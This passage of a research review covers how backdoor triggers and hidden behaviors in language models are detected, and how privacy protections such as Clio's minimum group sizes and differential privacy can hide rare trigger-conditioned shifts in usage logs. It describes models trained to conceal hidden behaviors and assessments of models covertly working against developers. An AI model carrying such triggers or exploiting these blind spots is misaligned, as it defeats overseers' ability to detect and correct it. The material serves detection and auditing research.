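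According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had a fixed response to their trigger, with no false alarms among 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be about 20%. If one model in 1,000 had a planted trigger, even a 1% rate would produce about 11 false alarms for every real detection. The scanner had more difficulty with varied responses. It recovered working triggers in most but not all of six models trained to write insecure code.

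Other methods try to detect when a model is about to act on a trigger. Simple classifiers of the model's internal activity scored above 0.99 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale, even when their training examples contained no information about the trigger. But a classifier can be trained to detect the wrong signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model that switches from English to French after a Latin phrase. Classifiers trained to identify the language still labeled the text English through much of the network.

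Finding a signal doesn't prove that it causes the behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to separate prompts with and without a trigger almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the response.

Internal readings can also help detect gradual changes. In the Qwen model that Kaplan trained on harmful medical advice, the readings moved steadily as the share of harmful advice in the training data grew, but the model's answers after reasoning hardly changed until that share reached 90%.

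In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an AI investigator can use such tools in a complete audit. They trained 56 models with hidden behaviors, some of which appeared in many replies and others only in certain contexts. With ordinary chat, the investigator identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs, although it could make ten guesses per run. The best tool, which used a second model to write varied prompts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0% without access to the target's internals. Tools that read internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools.

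### Planted and accidental triggers compared

Haselhorst and colleagues tested one detector on models with planted triggers and on models that companies had released. They trained a clean reference model to match a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looked for other prompts where the two still differed. The detector ranked 518 groups of prompts and would score 1 if it put all the relevant groups first. On eight models with planted triggers, it scored 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random rankings.

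The results were weaker for censorship of politically sensitive topics in two released Chinese models, where a random ranking would score 0.16. The score was 0.30 or 0.54 for Qwen2.5, depending on how the team measured the differences, and about 0.22 for DeepSeek, with no relevant group in the top ten. Haselhorst and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had trained the censorship deliberately, so this isn't a clean test of accidental triggers. They also warn that hidden behaviors researchers train into test models may be easier to detect than those that arise naturally.

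Microsoft's scanner will probably do worse on accidental triggers too, because it looks for memorized poisoned training data and works best when the trigger forces a fixed response. The fishing-trip question appeared in no training example and produced misaligned answers only 8.7% of the time. But people ask questions like that in ordinary use, so black-box searches and logs may find accidental triggers that a scanner misses. A secret phrase chosen by an attacker might never appear in the searches or the logs.

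Successful detection also depends on how researchers create the hidden behavior. In *AuditBench*, the best tool worked in more than 80% of runs on models trained with documents describing the behavior. It helped much less with models trained on example conversations, and the benefit largely disappeared when the researchers also used their stronger method of training those models not to confess. An average score is therefore a poor guide to how well a tool will work on a new model whose hidden behavior arose in some other way.

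A provider could test its log search more directly by planting shifts of different sizes in a copy of its data. For example, it could use a model with a known trigger to regenerate the replies in 50 conversations and record how often the search finds the pattern. Repeating this with 500 conversations, or with a trigger that works only one time in ten, would show how large a shift must be for the search to detect it.

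## What privacy protection hides from the analyst

Labeling, searching and replaying conversations all require a person or a program to read them. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and their employers' plans, so providers limit who can read which conversations. These limits slowed Anthropic's search for its 2025 serving faults, and they can also hide context-conditioned shifts.

### Clio and its minimum group sizes

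Anthropic built Clio so that its staff could study how people use Claude without reading their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five main steps:

1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details. Programs record simpler features, such as the number of turns.
2. Software turns one of these answers into an embedding and groups conversations with similar answers.
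3. Clio drops groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another check by a model removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

The analyst then browses the groups on a map and can color them by another feature, such as the share of refusals.

In a test on 19,476 artificial chats, Clio assigned 94% to the correct topic out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. On chats about harmful subjects, it got 84% right. People who checked 200 real conversations found 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests. Clio is therefore probably less reliable on the conversations where a behavior shift that depends on conversation length would appear.

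Those figures cover topics, and Anthropic has not validated the accuracy of Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, on questions about the model's behavior. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that group descriptions tend to exaggerate problems, for example by calling ordinary agreement "uncritical sycophancy." Two runs on the same data produce different groups. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure prevalence. Those estimates still need human labels to correct for the grader's mistakes, but nobody reads the conversations in research runs.

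The minimum group sizes hide rare contexts. If the minimum is 50 conversations, analysts can't see a context that occurs in less than 0.02% of a 250,000-conversation sample. A trigger found in one conversation in 10,000 would appear about 25 times in that sample, and Clio would drop the group even if the model misbehaved every time. A sample of a million would contain about 100 cases, but they would form a group only if their summaries were similar. If the trigger phrase turned up in recipes, homework and code, the cases would be scattered across many groups.

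Combinations of features are more likely to fall below the minimum than single features are. Suppose 2% of the 250,000 conversations are about mental health and 0.5% of those run past 100 turns. Only 25 conversations have both features, and they may come from a handful of heavy users. An analyst who already suspects that behavior shifts in long chats can run Clio on those alone, but one searching for unknown contexts wouldn't know to do so.

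Anthropic merges some small groups instead of dropping them, which can hide a shift too. If 30 conversations with a 20% rate of some behavior join 970 with a 1% rate, the merged group has a rate of about 1.6%. Removing private details can also delete the trigger. In the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the trigger was a name, which is the kind of detail Clio's models are told to omit.

Anthropic plans to raise the minimums "substantially" because outside testers linked one group to a popular open-source project. A tenfold increase, to 500 conversations, would hide all contexts that make up less than 0.2% of the sample.

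For safety investigations, Tamkin and colleagues switch off the minimum sizes and the final check, and a few authorized Anthropic employees can trace results to accounts. They say Clio still isn't useful for finding rare patterns, because it works by finding similarities across many conversations.

Anthropic does publish some very low rates. According to its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations found that requests that broke its election rules made up about 0.002% of US conversations. That is five cases at most, far too few to compare short chats with long ones. With five cases, the 95% interval runs from about 0.0006% to 0.005%.

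### Differential privacy

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions to leave out private details. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found that such layered protections can still leak private facts. Anthropic told them it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. Anthropic also had privacy researchers at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from its published summaries, and they couldn't. Annamalai and colleagues argue that only a mathematical guarantee would be enough protection.

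*Differential privacy* is such a guarantee. It requires that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more protection. Before publishing a count, the provider can add Laplace noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε.

| ε | Largest change in probability | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance that ten cases appear as zero or fewer |
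|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7-fold | 1.4 | 0.002% |
| 0.1 | 1.1-fold | 14 | 18% |

At ε = 0.1, an empty group would appear to contain ten or more cases 18% of the time, so the analyst can't reliably tell ten cases from none.

Privacy noise hides common shifts much less than rare ones. Suppose a behavior appears in 100 of 10,000 short chats and 150 of 10,000 long ones. The difference is about 3.2 standard errors without added noise, almost the same at ε = 1, and 2.0 at ε = 0.1. With ten times as many chats, the noise at ε = 0.1 would hardly matter, because its size doesn't grow with the data.

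Searching for unknown contexts quickly weakens the privacy guarantee because the privacy loss adds up across published counts. If 1,000 overlapping contexts share a total ε of 1, each gets 0.001 under the simplest accounting, and the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 1,400. More refined accounting can reduce that to the low hundreds, which would still hide most rare contexts. Publishing new counts every week adds to the privacy loss in the same way.

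A newly discovered category needs extra protection, since its mere appearance could reveal that somebody discussed the subject. One standard method publishes a category only if its noisy count exceeds

1 + ln(1/2δ)/ε,

where δ (delta) is the accepted chance of revealing a category that contains one record. With δ at one in a million, the threshold is about 14 at ε = 1 and 132 at ε = 0.1. A group of ten that nobody had listed in advance would therefore usually stay hidden even at the weaker setting.

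Long conversations also increase the noise needed when the provider counts turns. If one conversation can contribute 300 turns, protecting it at ε = 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 424. Counting only one randomly chosen turn per conversation reduces this to about 1.4.

*Urania* (2025) applies differential privacy to summaries of chatbot use. A language model extracts keywords from the conversations, and differentially private methods then group the conversations, choose which keywords to release and count them. The privacy guarantee holds even if the model fails to remove private details. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), Google applies the method to image generation and editing. That paper reports that in tests against a simplified version of Clio, Urania leaked less about which conversations were in the data, and evaluators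 preferred its summaries.

The evaluators' preference doesn't show that Urania would find rare contexts, because general, frequent keywords can make a summary easy to read while leaving out the unusual detail that changed the model's behavior. Urania also summarizes what users ask for, so a search for behavior shifts would have to add labels for the replies. Its privacy guarantee covers individual conversations, so someone with 50 conversations in the data has weaker protection than someone with one.

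### When missing traffic distorts a comparison

Some conversations never reach the analyst. The ChatGPT study by Williams and colleagues, for example, left out business customers, temporary chats, users who had opted out, and conversations with attachments, which the team's software couldn't process.

Whether this distorts a comparison by length depends on what is missing at each length. Let m be the missing share, k the behavior's rate in the chats the analyst has and e its rate in the missing ones. The error in the difference between long and short chats is

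m_long · (k_long − e_long) − m_short · (k_short − e_short).

The figures in this table are invented.

| Missing chats | True rate, short and long | Rate in the logs, short and long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those of a random half of users | 2.0% and 3.0% | 2.0% and 3.0% | No distortion |
| Business chats: 30% of chats at each length, with rates 1 point lower | 1.7% and 2.7% | 2.0% and 3.0% | Levels wrong, difference right |
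| Chats with files: 20% at each length, and the only ones in which length matters | 2.0% and 2.8% | 2.0% and 2.0% | A real shift disappears |
| Half of short personal chats and 90% of long ones | 1.8% and 1.8% | 1.4% and 1.1% | A false decline appears |

In the last row, personal chats are 20% of traffic at each length, and the behavior occurs in 5% of them and 1% of other chats. The logs show a decline with length because users keep more of their long personal chats private. Comparing personal chats only with each other would remove the error. No adjustment helps with the files, because the logs contain no examples of the context that matters. The provider could test that context by adding files to logged prefixes and replaying them.

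A provider can often count the chats it excludes, and their turns, without reading them. This gives m, the share of chats missing at each length, but leaves e, the rate of the behavior in those chats, unknown. If the logs show a rate of 2% and a fifth of the traffic is missing, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 21.6%. To narrow that range, an analyst has to assume something about how much the missing chats differ from the logged ones.

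### Long conversations and repeat users

To prepare the DelusionEval data, Moore and colleagues used software to detect and replace identifiers, and then eight researchers looked for any it had missed. This worked for the 20-message windows but not for longer histories, so Moore and colleagues kept the extended versions private. Outside researchers therefore can't rerun the part of the study that found behavior getting worse with more context.

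The more messages a record contains, the more likely the software is to miss an identifier. Suppose every second message contains an identifier and the software misses 1% of them. It would then remove every identifier from a window of 20 messages about 90% of the time, but from a history of 370 messages only 16% of the time.

Removing every name may not be enough to protect privacy, because details that are harmless alone can identify a person when combined. Five unrelated details that each apply to one person in 100 would together apply to one in 10 billion, and fewer than 10 billion people are alive. A person who talks to a chatbot for weeks will probably mention far more than five such details.

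Anonymizing can also create a false shift. If the software replaces a friend's name with one invented name at turn 3 and a different one at turn 200, a model that replays the conversation may seem to lose track of who is who as the chat goes on. The analyst can check for this by replaying some of the original conversations inside the provider's systems and comparing the results.

An analyst can see shifts that depend on stored memory, or on a user's habits over several months, only by linking one person's chats. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* tells users that Clio never analyzes a specific individual's behavior. Each research study also draws its own random sample, and Anthropic says it would reconsider its privacy analysis before supporting research that follows people over time.

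A random sample of conversations rarely contains the same person twice. If it includes one conversation in 1,000, someone with 100 conversations has about a 0.5% chance of appearing more than once. To measure how the model's behavior toward each person changed, the provider would have to sample people instead, calculate the change for each one, and release only the average change.

Analysts can also ask users for permission. People who take part in Anthropic's interview studies agree to let the company combine their answers with summaries of how they use Claude. Anthropic may also compare one person's answers across studies. But volunteers may differ from other users, and this approach leaves out the traffic of people who don't volunteer.

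### Retention rules and users' objections

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation limits how long companies may keep personal data and whether they may reuse it for a new purpose. It makes some allowances for research and statistics, and it doesn't apply to truly anonymous data. Anthropic checks the summaries it releases against draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, under which nobody should be able to single out one person in the data, match the data to records held elsewhere, or infer something specific about an individual.

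A weekly count can meet that standard, but a conversation prefix usually can't because almost every long conversation is unique. A provider may therefore be able to keep its charts for years but not the text it needs for replay. If it deleted conversations after 30 days, it couldn't regrade last year's replies with a new grader, check whether a behavior discovered in June existed in January, or tell whether a change at New Year had also happened the year before. Keeping a smaller set of conversations from users who agree to longer storage would help, as long as the analyst accounts for the ways these volunteers may differ from other users.

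Some business customers don't let the provider keep any content. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* announced Private Safety Processing for them. Automated systems check the content for serious abuse without showing it to OpenAI's staff, then discard it and keep only narrowly defined signals. CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* describes this as a partial answer to companies' worries about where their data goes. The system could count behaviors that OpenAI had defined beforehand, but analysts couldn't go back and look for others because there would be no old conversations to search.

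Users may object even when nobody reads their chats. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some people might find Clio invasive and trust Anthropic less. They argue that the tool reveals harms that tests before release can't anticipate, and that publishing how it works helps set norms for such analysis. This is a reasonable case for counting harmful replies, but it doesn't settle whether people who object should be included by default. Letting them opt out respects their wishes but can bias the logs, particularly if people in distress are the most likely to opt out.

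### Access for outside researchers

In spring 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies of Claude traffic. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that each team studied about 250,000 conversations but received only group descriptions and counts. The teams first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the chats. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, and these errors were hard to catch because no one could read the conversations. Anthropic withheld the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that the wording had misled the model.

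In early results, the Oxford team also found that Claude's refusals and disagreement were correlated with users pushing back. Users may push back because Claude refused, or Claude may disagree because users were already arguing. Conversation-level counts can't distinguish these explanations because a label for the whole conversation doesn't show which came first. Labeling each turn would show the order, and edited replay could then test the cause.

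Anthropic also removed descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. Those methods are contexts that change the model's behavior, so outsiders can't see some of the most relevant cases. Withholding them is sensible, though, because publishing them would help others do the same. The removals and edits affected less than 5% of the conversations in each study.

Outsiders could learn more if their programs ran on full conversations inside a secure system that released only agreed results. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) describes Carly Tryens's argument for such an "enclave", published by the auditing organization AVERI, as a middle way between sharing everything and sharing nothing. An enclave could return the rates from an edited replay without revealing any prefix, but it would still need a minimum group size or added noise to protect people in small groups.

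OpenAI has instead invited assessors into the company. In September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organizations. The table draws on the terms that Apollo Research published in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce published in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and on OpenAI's text as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

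| Assessor | Question or task | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Models, training data, test results and records of flagged behavior |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Models' internal activity |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
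| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behavior | A few models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts |

The first assessments focus mainly on training and on OpenAI's internal use of its models. They may reveal context-conditioned shifts there, especially in the long tasks that agents do for employees. But they aren't designed to measure how often a shift affects the public, and OpenAI's staff probably use the models quite differently from people who confide in ChatGPT.

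In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have very narrow access and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, may ask it to redact non-public information, and doesn't let it publish results about models used only internally. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

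The length of the visits also limits what the teams can find. Transluce's staff will be at OpenAI for six weeks and Apollo's six-person team for four months, so both could miss a shift that develops over a year. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.
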